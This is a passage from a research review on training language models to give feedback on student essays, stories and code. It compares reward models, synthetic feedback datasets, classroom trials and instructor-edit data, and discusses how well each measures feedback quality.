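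Researchers can also train a scoring model on human ratings and use it in place of the judge. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for comments on short stories, partly because there was no public data on writers' revisions for a method like PROF. They used 1,920 generated comments that people had rated on three questions: whether the comment identifies the story's biggest problem, whether it is specific to the story, and whether following it would improve the story. They trained one small scoring model for each question. The feedback model then wrote eight comments on each story, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the average for that story.

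Five people with experience of writing or editing rated the comments from 1 to 5 for how constructive they were. Comments from the open model Gemma averaged 3.55 before this training and 3.69 after training on all three scores. Training on the third score alone gave the highest average, 4.01, while Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.19 without extra training. For the third score, raters predict how a comment would affect the revision, so it combines the two ideas of quality that diverged in PROF. However, nobody revised a story, and none of the three scores separately measures whether a comment is true.

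The study also shows that training can raise a model's score on one measure and still produce worse comments. A version trained only to identify the biggest problem scored highest at doing so on all three story collections, but a panel of judge models ranked it last among eight versions on two of them. The panel is an imperfect guide, since its verdicts correlated with the human ratings at only 0.23 to 0.38, depending on the quality rated. The small scoring models did somewhat better, at 0.35 to 0.53.

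### Evidence from real recipients

Most later work has not taken the obvious next step of replacing the simulated student with a real one. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) applies DPO to maths tutoring and judges each tutor message partly by whether the student's next answer is likely to be correct. The DPO model beat GPT-4o, the human tutors and a model that imitated those tutors, but another model predicted the students' answers.

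*ActReview* (2026) uses authors' replies to peer reviews to create training comments. Reviewers of scientific papers often name a problem without saying how to fix it, and the authors' replies often reveal a fix. GPT-5.4 received each criticism with the matching reply and wrote a new comment that names the problem and suggests a revision. Human checkers found 84.8% of 500 such comments acceptable. The reply shows how one author dealt with the criticism, which a judge model can't know from the criticism alone, though the author may have chosen the easiest answer rather than the best one.

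Real students revised their essays in a randomised trial at the University of Michigan, again in introductory economics. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, gave teaching assistants comments that GPT-4o had drafted from the grading rubric. The assistants could use, edit or reject them. Each of the 354 students received AI-assisted comments on one assignment and comments from an assistant working without AI on the other. The trial tests whether good teaching and good revisions conflict, but it does not test PROF because it used no preference training.

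In this trial, the AI-assisted comments did better at guiding students without revealing the answer, and students who received them wrote better revisions. Those revisions scored about five percentage points higher, or half a standard deviation, after adjustment for the first draft. The style of the comments may not explain the difference, because the AI-assisted comments were also much longer, at 286 words per essay compared with 157.

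GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same rubric it had used to draft the comments. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgements on individual rubric items and 85.8% of GPT-5's, so a newer judge would probably have changed little.

The students also took a test after handing in their revisions. Those who had received AI-assisted comments did no better than the others after Lu and colleagues adjusted for the quality of both drafts and other differences. The average scores were 59% and 56%. Lu and colleagues suspect that one revision gives too little practice on each idea to change what students know. A method that trains on revised essays, even ones by real students, could therefore produce comments that improve the essay but teach very little.

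## Essay feedback written and selected by language models

In the Michigan trial, teaching assistants could correct or reject GPT-4o's drafts before students received them. Other researchers train small models on comments written entirely by a larger language model. Such comments are cheap to produce, raise fewer privacy problems than real coursework and don't depend on an instructor's patience. But many are as vague as the comments they replace, so developers still have to choose which ones to train on.

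### A simulated student and a simulated teacher

In *SEFL*, Zhang, Dilling and colleagues (2025) generated both the student work and the feedback. Two copies of the open model Llama-3.1-70B produced each training pair in a short conversation.

1. The teacher copy received a text from a collection of educational web pages and wrote a short university-level assignment about it.
2. The student copy answered. Its prompt told it to make "obvious mistakes" and to return a description of each mistake along with the answer.
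3. The teacher copy commented on the answer as a whole and on each mistake. Its prompt asked for constructive feedback and ruled out grades.

In a trial of 5,000 conversations, Llama produced only 2,513 that had the right format and tied every comment to an error. Qwen2.5-72B, another open model, produced 454, so the researchers used Llama for the full dataset of 19,841 pairs. The average answer has 168 words and 2.5 errors, and the average feedback has 121 words. The researchers kept the feedback short because they suspected that long comments are counterproductive.

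The format check could not detect a false comment, and neither could a further check that measured how similar in meaning each comment was to the error it addressed.

The teacher copy also had an easy task, because it apparently read the student's whole reply, including the list of mistakes, and did not have to find them. The paper's example of a fine-tuned model at work includes no such list, so a small model trained on these comments has to find the mistakes itself. The mistakes are at least present in the answer, unlike the missing context in the code review data.

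### Win rates and what they reward

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and compared each with its original version on held-out assignments. Three people who work in higher education, two with a background in computer science and one in engineering education, picked the better of two comments. Four language models did the same task. The table shows how often each judge preferred the fine-tuned version.

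| Judge | Qwen 0.5B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 94% | 97% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Rater 2 | 85% | 85% | 61% | 45% | 77% |
| Rater 3 | 85% | 81% | 65% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 79% | 71% | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 91% | 74% | 71% | 65% |
| Command R+ | 62% | 27% | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 79% | 77% | 65% | 19% |

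The human raters preferred the fine-tuned version in 14 of the 15 cases. The judge models agreed for the smallest model but split over the largest, where DeepSeek-V3 chose the original four times out of five and the human raters chose the fine-tuned version just as often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may help larger models less, and that Command R+ may be worse at following the judging instructions. The sample was small, with 150 examples in all, and the percentages are consistent with about 30 comparisons per model. Agreement between pairs of human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.63.

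For the smallest models, the original version was easy to improve on. One assignment asked about the lasting effects of the Bhopal disaster, a gas leak in India. The original Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote its own essay on the subject instead of commenting on the student's answer. The fine-tuned version wrote feedback, which the paper presents as an example of the method. The feedback advised the student to mention the raised risk of cancer, neurological damage and reproductive problems, but the answer already listed cancers, mental and physical disabilities, and sterility. The rest of the advice, to add statistics and propose concrete solutions, would fit an essay on almost any disaster.

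The instructions to the judges also favoured the fine-tuned models. Both human and model judges had to value concise feedback over long explanations, and fine-tuning had taught the models to be concise, so some of the wins are probably due to brevity. The study also can't show that synthetic comments make better training data than human ones, because it has no model trained on human comments.

### Faults the raters still found

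The raters thought the assignment, answer and feedback fitted together in more than 75% of cases. Their written remarks describe specific faults. Llama-3.2-3B sometimes repeated the assignment without suggesting anything. Llama-3.2-1B was more specific but could sound harsh, Llama-3.1-8B often missed key aspects of the answer, and Qwen2.5-14B was wordy. When comparing the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a rater noticed a complaint about "unnecessary dialogue" in an answer that had no dialogue.

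Many of the answers were too short or incomplete, and all the models produced feedback that failed to mention this. One rater called a comment "completely made up" because the answer contained nothing to comment on.

The prompts probably caused this. The simulated teacher had to respond to each mistake on the student's list, and a student that stops too early is unlikely to list that as a mistake. If so, the training data contain many short answers paired with comments on something else, and the small models learned to comment the same way. The prompts also required every answer to contain mistakes, so the models saw few if any examples in which the right feedback was that the answer was fine.

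The study uses no real student work in training or testing. Zhang and colleagues warn that the feedback may not suit real classrooms, and that longer or more specialised assignments may need other data. A language model's deliberate errors are also probably easier to spot than a student's genuine ones.

### How FeedEval scores a comment

*FeedEval* criticises other researchers for training models on generated essay feedback without checking its quality. It uses 10,686 essays by pupils in grades 8 and 10, each scored by people on several traits, such as word choice and organisation. For each essay, GPT-5.1 received the text, the human scores and the rubric's description of each score, and wrote eight versions of the feedback, with at most three sentences per trait.

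The versions varied in quality even when the same model wrote them from the same prompt. In feedback on one pupil's spelling and punctuation, the better version quoted "harrassment", "occures" and "dont", while the worse one said that the essay had several grammatical errors and that the writer should correct them.

FeedEval picks the best version with three small scoring models, each based on a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters.

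Specificity is about how much the feedback refers to the essay. If f is the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay, and c is the share of the essay's sentences that the feedback refers to, then

specificity = 2fc / (f + c)

Feedback in which three of four sentences quote the essay, but which covers only five of the essay's 20 sentences, scores 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 1, or 0.375. GPT-4o found the quotations, and the researchers ranked different comments on the same essay by this formula. They trained the scoring model on 41,730 pairs with the loss

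loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) − 0.5 )

Here r is the score the model gives a comment. The loss resembles the DPO loss, but it trains a model to score comments rather than write them. The 0.5 pushes the model to separate the two scores by a clear margin.

Feedback is helpful if it gives the student something to act on. The 14,158 training pairs for helpfulness came from three sources. The first was university students' decisions to accept or ignore a language model's suggestions. The second was people's rankings of comments on reading exercises. The third was 45 human comments, each paired with a GPT-5.1 rewrite, which the researchers always marked as better.

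Validity means that the feedback fits the rubric's description of the score the essay received. The researchers paired about 100,000 comments with either the right description or the description of a different score, and trained the model to tell whether each pairing was correct.

None of these scores measures whether a particular criticism is true. A comment that quotes a sentence can be wrong about it and still be just as specific, and the validity model's input doesn't include the essay.

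### Agreement with teachers

Three teachers with master's degrees in English education compared 450 pairs of comments, 150 for each dimension. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the same comment as the teacher.

| Scorer | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeedEval | 82.0% | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1, best prompt | 75.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best prompt | 78.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% |

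Small models with the right training beat much larger ones, although their kappas, between 0.52 and 0.62, are less impressive than the percentages. Part of their advantage comes from definitions they share with the teachers. Following their guidelines, the teachers judged whether the feedback referred evenly to different parts of the essay, which is close to what the specificity formula counts. GPT-5.1 had a much shorter description. The results therefore show that FeedEval applies its own standard well, but not whether that standard identifies good feedback.

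### Training on high-scored and low-scored feedback

To test whether selection affects training, the researchers fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to write a score and a comment for every trait. They trained one version of each model on the comments that FeedEval scored highest among the eight, and another on those it scored lowest. They trained two further versions on the comments that GPT-5.1 itself judged best and worst.

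The fine-tuned Qwen3 models then commented on essays, and two very small language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, revised the essays using those comments. The researchers took this design from PROF. A separate scoring model graded the revisions. Essays improved more after comments from the model trained on FeedEval's high-scored feedback than after comments from the model trained on its low-scored feedback. When GPT-5.1 selected the training comments, training on the "best" ones did not consistently lead to better revisions than training on the "worst". The paper shows these gains in a chart and discusses only their direction, but it gives numbers for two related tests.

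One evaluation measured how closely the fine-tuned models' essay scores agreed with human scores, using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Model | Scores only | Selected by | Low-scored feedback | High-scored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.528 | FeedEval | 0.562 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3 | 0.528 | GPT-5.1 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
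| Qwen3 | 0.689 | FeedEval | 0.676 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3 | 0.689 | GPT-5.1 | 0.678 | 0.681 |

Across two models and nine traits, feedback that FeedEval rated highly beat feedback it rated poorly in all 18 comparisons, though the differences were small. Feedback that GPT-5.1 rated highly won nine of the 18, as expected by chance. Qwen3 scored essays about as well when trained on scores alone, so for that model the good feedback added almost nothing to scoring and the poor feedback slightly harmed it.

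The other test used GPT-5.1's original comments directly, without training a model on them. The teachers rated feedback on 300 essays that FeedEval had scored high or low, using scales from 1 to 5. The high-scored feedback averaged 4.67 for usefulness in revision, and the low-scored feedback averaged 1.30. The averages were 3.62 and 1.53 for reflecting the essay accurately, and 3.02 and 2.05 for fit with the rubric. When the teachers compared revisions by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they preferred the one based on high-scored feedback 70.3% of the time.

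A strong model's comments on a single essay can range from very useful to nearly useless, and a filter can separate the two. Length does not explain the difference, because the high-scored feedback was slightly shorter, with 256 words per essay compared with 272.

The experiment provides less evidence about false comments, because the high-scored and low-scored sets hardly differed in validity. On FeedEval's own scales, they averaged 0.574 and 0.029 for specificity and 0.423 and 0.048 for helpfulness, but 0.202 and 0.189 for validity. The validity scores may be so close because GPT-5.1 had the human scores when it wrote all eight versions. In effect, the researchers compared specific, actionable training comments with vague ones. The result agrees with the filtering experiment on code reviews, where Liu and colleagues also got more specific output by removing vague comments.

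### What the simulated revisions measure

The researchers argue that very small models are a reasonable stand-in for learners because they write badly enough to benefit from feedback. They accept that tests with real students are ultimately necessary, as their own example shows.

A pupil had written a short, confused paragraph in favour of computers, and the scoring model gave it 1 out of 6 on all five traits. With the high-scored feedback, the small model produced an essay that got 4 on every trait. But the first five sentences of that essay copy the assignment's introduction word for word, and most of the rest is new text that uses little of the pupil's paragraph. The revision based on low-scored feedback also borrowed heavily from the assignment, and got 3 on four traits and 4 on the other.

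The reviser was supposed to stand in for a weak writer, but it replaced the writer's essay. The grader apparently did not penalize the copying. Its agreement with human scores was 0.689 on essays by pupils, and there is no corresponding figure for essays by language models. The grader was also a version of Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the comments under test. The teachers' 70.3% is some protection against a grader that scores oddly, but it applies to GPT-5.1's original comments, not to those of the fine-tuned models.

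### Which faults disappear and which are new

Synthetic comments remove some human faults, most clearly sloppy wording. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), four judges ranked a ChatGPT comment alongside the top three human comments on the same code. They significantly preferred ChatGPT's comment, even to the answer the asker had accepted. According to the paper, judges could sometimes recognise ChatGPT by its polished grammar and wording, so style may account for part of the preference. All the requests were also self-contained, so the comparison left out cases where a reviewer needs to know the project.

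Synthetic data could also solve the problem of missing context. If the generating model and the model in training receive the same input, no training comment can depend on a conversation or file that only a human reviewer knew about. Neither SEFL nor FeedEval takes full advantage of this, because SEFL's teacher model apparently had the list of mistakes and FeedEval gave GPT-5.1 the human scores. The models trained on GPT-5.1's comments have to predict those scores first. FeedEval also instructed GPT-5.1 to give only praise where the writing scored well on the rubric, so a model that predicts too high a score will probably praise a weakness.

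The most serious new fault is the generating model's own errors. Kumar and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to generate feedback on Java programs, and they say that the model limits the quality of that feedback. Bulut and Walsh (2026), in *A Multi-Agent System for Feedback Quality Assurance*, consider generated feedback so unpredictable that they built a system of seven software agents to check and revise it until it meets set standards.

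A language model's errors may be rarer than human ones and still do more damage, because a single model tends to repeat them. Different tutors make different mistakes, so sampling from the trained model at a low temperature can remove them. But if one language model writes all the comments and misdiagnoses a tenth of the programs in the same way every time, a model trained on those comments will be wrong on that tenth at any temperature. Choosing the best of eight comments doesn't help either if all eight contain the error.

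Generated feedback is also uniform in style. When Llama rewrote the code reviews for CuRev, 74% of the resulting comments began with "Consider". Generated feedback also varies less with the situation. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six prompted models with teachers in three writing courses. Between drafts, the teacher's comments changed significantly in five types of feedback, while the best model's changed in three and some models' in none. A small model trained on such comments has no examples of this adjustment to learn from. Using comments from several models might reduce both the uniformity of style and the repeated errors, provided the models do not have the same tendencies.

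Excess length is easier to prevent. Language models write long feedback by default, and Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) found in *SEFORA* that the more the models write, the less well their feedback matches instructors' comments. But SEFL's prompts kept feedback to an average of 121 words, and the fine-tuned models mostly learned to be brief.

Direct comparisons of human and synthetic training data come mainly from related tasks. *FEAT* (Seo and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback for learners of English, but tested data for training models to rank comments, not write them. People ranked the comments in one dataset, and language models produced the other without human help. Mixing 5–10% of the human-ranked data into the generated data gave better results than using the human-ranked data alone. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) reports that an emotion classifier trained on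 social media comments written by language models did about as well as one trained on real comments. But a classifier only has to recognise an emotion, so it can learn from comments that would be poor examples for a model learning to write.

A fair test for feedback would use the same student work for both kinds of review. Researchers could have a current language model review each of the 434 project reports from North Carolina, then train one copy of a small model on the instructors' reviews and another on the generated ones. Instructors who did not know which model wrote which comments could then count the false statements and stock sentences in each model's output. A third copy, trained mostly on generated reviews with a few dozen of the instructors' own, would show whether the benefit that Seo and colleagues found from a little human data extends to writing comments.

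## Whether instructors' comments are the right standard

Whether a training comment counts as noisy depends on the standard used to judge it. If the standard is what experienced instructors write, a model should match them, and a filter that deletes their short or vague remarks may remove part of the skill it is meant to learn. Instructors' comments are only a starting point if the standard is what helps students, and a model should then try to improve on them. Studies from 2026 support both positions, but they measure different things.

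### Matching instructors on college essays

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues argue for matching instructors' comments. They reason that there is no agreed definition of good writing feedback, whereas an instructor knows the goals of the course and has already decided what matters most in a given draft. The researchers' collection, SEFORA, contains 564 drafts by 155 students in nine classes of a university English department. The instructors marked 5,684 passages and nearly always added a written comment. They seldom corrected surface errors and often asked the writer questions, for example about how to develop an idea.

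To measure the match, they split each piece of feedback into units that each address one aspect of the writing. A language model scores every pair of instructor and model units from 0 (unrelated or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent). An algorithm then pairs the units one to one, maximizing the total similarity, S.

precision = S / (4 × number of model units)

recall = S / (4 × number of instructor units)

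Suppose an instructor makes two comments on a paragraph, and a model makes one that partly agrees with one of them and scores 2 out of 4 for similarity. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/8. If the model adds three unrelated comments, precision falls to 2/16 and recall stays the same.

The researchers tried 74 combinations of model and prompt on 3,499 paragraphs that instructors had commented on, and none reached an F1 of 0.4. The table shows results for prompts that asked for only the most important comment, except in the last column, where the prompts set no limit on the number of comments.

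| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.288 | 0.267 | 0.277 | 0.159 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.374 | 0.268 | 0.312 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.376 | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.136 |

Without a limit, the models wrote many more comments, and GPT-5.1's score fell by more than half. Across all 74 combinations, the correlation between the number of comments and F1 was −0.84.

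The scores are low even with one comment per paragraph, and overproduction does not explain that. GPT-5.1's precision corresponds to an average similarity score of about 1.5, where a 2 means that two comments share an important point but differ on another. The model usually commented on something the instructor had not chosen to raise.

An F1 of 0.32 is hard to judge because the study does not show how well a second instructor would match the first. In Hanawa and colleagues' study, the two annotators who commented on the same learners' essays matched each other with an F1 of 0.44. The scoring was different, so the comparison is rough, but people probably could not match each other perfectly either.

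A writing expert's rankings of 60 generated comments correlated well with the scores (0.84). But the expert ranked the comments by comparing them with the instructor's own, so this confirms only that the method measures agreement with the instructor. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues acknowledge that they treat instructors' comments as the truth and did not measure helpfulness.

None of the models were fine-tuned on instructors' comments, so their low scores are not evidence against training models to imitate those comments. If anything, the scores are a reason to try it, since adding five sample comments to the prompt raised F1 by only about 0.017.

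### Praise on a final draft

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* presents FEEDTYPE, a benchmark built from 1,966 SEFORA paragraphs. It sorts comments into seven types: reminders of the assignment's requirements, explanations of concepts, requests for more detail, requests for clarification, mistakes, praise, and other. Six models commented on the same paragraphs, using prompts that included the whole essay, the draft stage and any earlier feedback.

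The table compares the comments of the composition course's instructor with those of Mistral-24B, the model that adapted most between drafts. It gives each comment type's share, leaving out the two rarest types.

| | Instructor: first draft | Revision | Final | Mistral-24B: first draft | Revision | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 29% | 17% | 7% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| More detail | 24% | 8% | 1% | 11% | 34% | 14% |
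| Clarification | 8% | 13% | 3% | 47% | 30% | 42% |
| Mistakes | 11% | 24% | 3% | 40% | 25% | 38% |
| Praise | 27% | 38% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three types of Mistral-24B's comments changed significantly between the first draft and the revision, but that number overstates how much it adapted, because the test counts a change in any direction. The instructor asked for less detail and pointed out more mistakes in the revision, while Mistral-24B did the opposite.

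The instructor also gave stronger and weaker students different kinds of comments. Praise made up 42% of comments to students with grades at or above the median and 27% of comments to the others, while reminders of the requirements made up 18% and 30%, respectively. Four of the six models showed a significant difference between the two groups in one type of comment each, but never in praise or reminders of the requirements. The other two models showed no significant difference in any type.

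One of the instructor's comments on a final draft is just "Nice." It fits any paragraph and asks for no change, so the filters for code reviews would classify it as noise. But a student who has handed in a final draft has no more revisions to make, and the comment at least tells them that the passage works. Deleting every such comment would leave a model with no examples where approval is the right response. However, the model can learn when to approve only if its input includes the draft stage.

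None of this shows that the instructor's pattern helps students. All the results on adaptation come from one instructor, and the final drafts contributed only about 100 paragraphs. Stronger students may have received more praise only because their paragraphs were better.

### Graders with and without AI drafts

The Michigan economics trial by Lu and colleagues is the best evidence that instructors' comments can be improved on. Eleven teaching assistants graded 1,366 essays and had GPT-4o's drafts for one of the two assignments. They were a strong comparison group because all had earned an A or A+ in the course and trained in giving feedback for a semester. In both conditions, they had the same detailed rubric and a store of comments from earlier semesters.

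The researchers had GPT-4.1 split the feedback into single points and rate each one. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of two researchers (kappas between 0.79 and 0.91).

| Share of points that met the standard | Assistants alone | Assistants with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Clear and specific enough to act on | 75.8% | 89.3% |
| Guides the student without giving the answer | 82.3% | 92.6% |
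| Supportive tone | 80.8% | 97.4% |

One student proposed a tax but did not discuss how large it should be. An assistant working alone wrote, "Remember to expand well on a thoughtful, well-reasoned solution", which would fit any essay on the topic. On a similar essay, an assistant who had an AI draft asked how to determine the efficient size of the tax.

The rating guide gives more examples of poor comments. "You should list the possible solutions" counts as vague. "Common resources lead to overconsumption, not overproduction" counts as cold, because it corrects the student without any suggestion or acknowledgement. Another comment says that an essay has a quotation but no citations, then adds that the quotation is "not at all relevant though".

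In the unaided comments, about a quarter of the criticisms and suggestions were too unclear to act on, and about a fifth of all points had a poor tone. A model trained on these comments would learn from the faulty ones too. Some of the faults probably come from a few comments repeated many times, because assistants in an earlier part of the project often reused stored comments for many students.

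The assistants did not necessarily think their comments were the best they could write. Several said in interviews they would have liked to add praise or guiding questions but had no time. Some had used the AI drafts on the first assignment and wanted to keep writing that way on the second, but could not do so regularly without the drafts. Their comments therefore reflect their workload as well as their judgement, and a model that matches the comments reproduces the effects of both.

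The ratings somewhat favour the AI drafts, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to be specific, to praise what was right and to ask questions that do not reveal the answer, and the ratings measure similar qualities. The revisions are a more independent test. Average scores rose from 47% to 69% between drafts with AI-assisted feedback and from 50% to 67% without it. Revisions were also better when assistants adopted more of the AI's criticisms, but the assistants chose which to adopt, so adopting them may not have caused the improvement.

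The trial also complicates the finding that models comment too much. On first drafts of the first assignment, assistants wrote an average of 10.5 comments with AI-drafted feedback and 6.6 without it. On the second assignment, the averages were 15.1 and 7.5. Most of the extra comments would have lowered precision under SEFORA's scoring, but the students in the trial who received them revised better.

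The assignments probably explain the difference. An economics essay's score depended on how many of about 35 requirements it met, so another valid comment could gain the student points. A personal essay has no such list, and the instructor has to choose what to raise. Neither the trial nor SEFORA shows whether more comments would help or hurt in a writing class. The trial used economics essays, and in SEFORA no student revised an essay using the models' comments.

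### What teachers change in AI drafts

If lack of time makes instructors' own comments worse, their corrections of AI drafts might be a better record of their judgement. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,349 drafts that 117 teachers received on the platform Tutoria. The students had written short answers to questions in subjects such as chemistry and computer science. For each answer, the teacher marked what was correct or incorrect, a language model drafted feedback, and the teacher could accept, edit or replace the draft.

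Teachers accepted 1,050 drafts (78%) unchanged. Fifty-seven of the 117 teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth changed about two thirds or more of their drafts.

The edits mostly made the feedback shorter and less explanatory. Editing cut the average length of these drafts from 48 words to 41. The researchers sorted 177 distinct edited drafts by the kind of information they gave. The share that explained something or suggested a strategy fell from 60% before editing to 48% afterwards, while the share that only praised or criticised, with almost no information, rose from zero to 7%.

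Some edits corrected a draft's judgement but introduced a new fault. One teacher replaced a draft's praise for a correct statement with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." The teacher may well have been right to withdraw the praise, but did not say what was missing. Another teacher cut an explanation and added a warning about possible plagiarism. The grounds for that suspicion were probably not in the model's input, so a model trained on the edit could learn to accuse students at random.

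The Michigan assistants described more constructive edits. They added hints, pointed to the passage that needed work, and merged several comments when a student had missed a whole concept. One student had written "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". GPT-4o had drafted a general question about how almond milk relates to its alternatives, and the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" The assistants also cut explanations to save students' time, as the Tutoria teachers did.

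### Edits as training data

Lu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on such edits, but they did not try it. Developers could train a model to imitate the finished comments, or use each draft and its edited version as a pair for preference training. Woodrow and colleagues included pairs like this in their probability course. A pair can be very informative because the two texts share most of their words and the difference shows what the teacher objected to, whereas a comment written from scratch shows only one of the things the teacher might have said.

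The Michigan ratings suggest that the finished comments would also be better to imitate than unaided ones. In the finished comments, 11% of the criticisms and suggestions were too unclear to act on, compared with 24% in the unaided ones. But the improvement may come from GPT-4o's drafts rather than the assistants' edits, since no group of students received unedited drafts for comparison.

The main difficulty is the drafts that teachers accepted unchanged. Treating all 1,050 accepted drafts from Tutoria as good examples would mean training mostly on synthetic comments, including any errors the teachers missed. Borchers and colleagues warn that teachers may accept a draft because they are short of time, not because they agree with it. An unchanged draft is better evidence of approval if it comes from a teacher who edits often, but relying on those teachers would give a small group's habits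 a large influence on the model.

Edits are likely to be better training data than unaided comments when graders check each draft against a rubric. Graders in Michigan did this and overruled 11% of GPT-4o's judgements about whether an essay met a requirement. When teachers mainly shorten drafts or accept them unread, the edits would teach a model little except to be brief. Sorting a few hundred edits by hand into corrections, added hints and cuts would show which kind a collection mostly contains.

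### Inferring an instructor's criteria

Another way to separate instructors' judgement from their wording is to work out the criteria behind their comments. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this without changing the model's weights.

1. A language model reads the training comments and the passages they refer to, and writes a list of criteria. Each criterion describes when to comment, what to raise and when not to use it, with examples from the real comments.
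2. The model uses the list to comment on passages that the expert also commented on, and records which criteria it used.
3. A judge model scores from 0 to 10 how closely each new comment matches the expert's in its concern and level of detail.
4. The model revises the criteria in light of the mismatches, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

The researchers tested the method on nine tasks, but only two used human-written comments. One had a single reviewer's comments on research proposals, and the other had notes on language learners' essays. In the other seven, a language model wrote the comments from an existing rubric. The table compares the criteria to both no guidance and a prompt containing the three most similar training comments.

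| | No guidance | Three similar comments | First list of criteria | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Learners' essays | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Average of the seven synthetic tasks | 2.16 | 3.48 | 4.31 | 4.60 |
| Average of all nine | 2.90 | 3.97 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The overall rise from 2.90 to 4.93 comes almost entirely from the synthetic tasks. The comments in those tasks followed a rubric, so the method had definite criteria to recover. The gains on real comments were 0.42 and 0.73. The gain on research proposals is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and it was measured on only three proposals. A reviewer's real comments may follow no consistent criteria, or may depend on knowledge that is not in the text.

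In principle, the method should remove one-off mistakes, because the instructions require criteria based on repeated patterns. Shared or habitual faults would survive, much as concentrated faults survive sampling at a low temperature. The model is even instructed to treat the comments as "behavior to imitate, not as a standard to improve upon". The scoring also favors imitation, since a comment that raised a more important problem than the expert's would lose points.

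Faults in individual comments can also reach the model, because the criteria quote real comments. The final list for research proposals includes "Citation needed!" and a remark that begins "I have no clue how you plan to investigate limitations and biases". The reviewer goes on to make a useful criticism, asking which metrics and models the student will use, but the example given to the model also includes the discouraging tone. The criterion for missing citations also quotes an unrelated complaint that the student had wandered off the topic.

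These faults are easy to find and correct, unlike faults in the weights of a fine-tuned model. The reviewer could read the final list of nine criteria in a few minutes, soften the harsh example and delete the misplaced one. Yoshida and colleagues did not test whether such corrections would improve the comments. Their score could not have detected an improvement, because it measures only how closely the output matches the expert's original comments.
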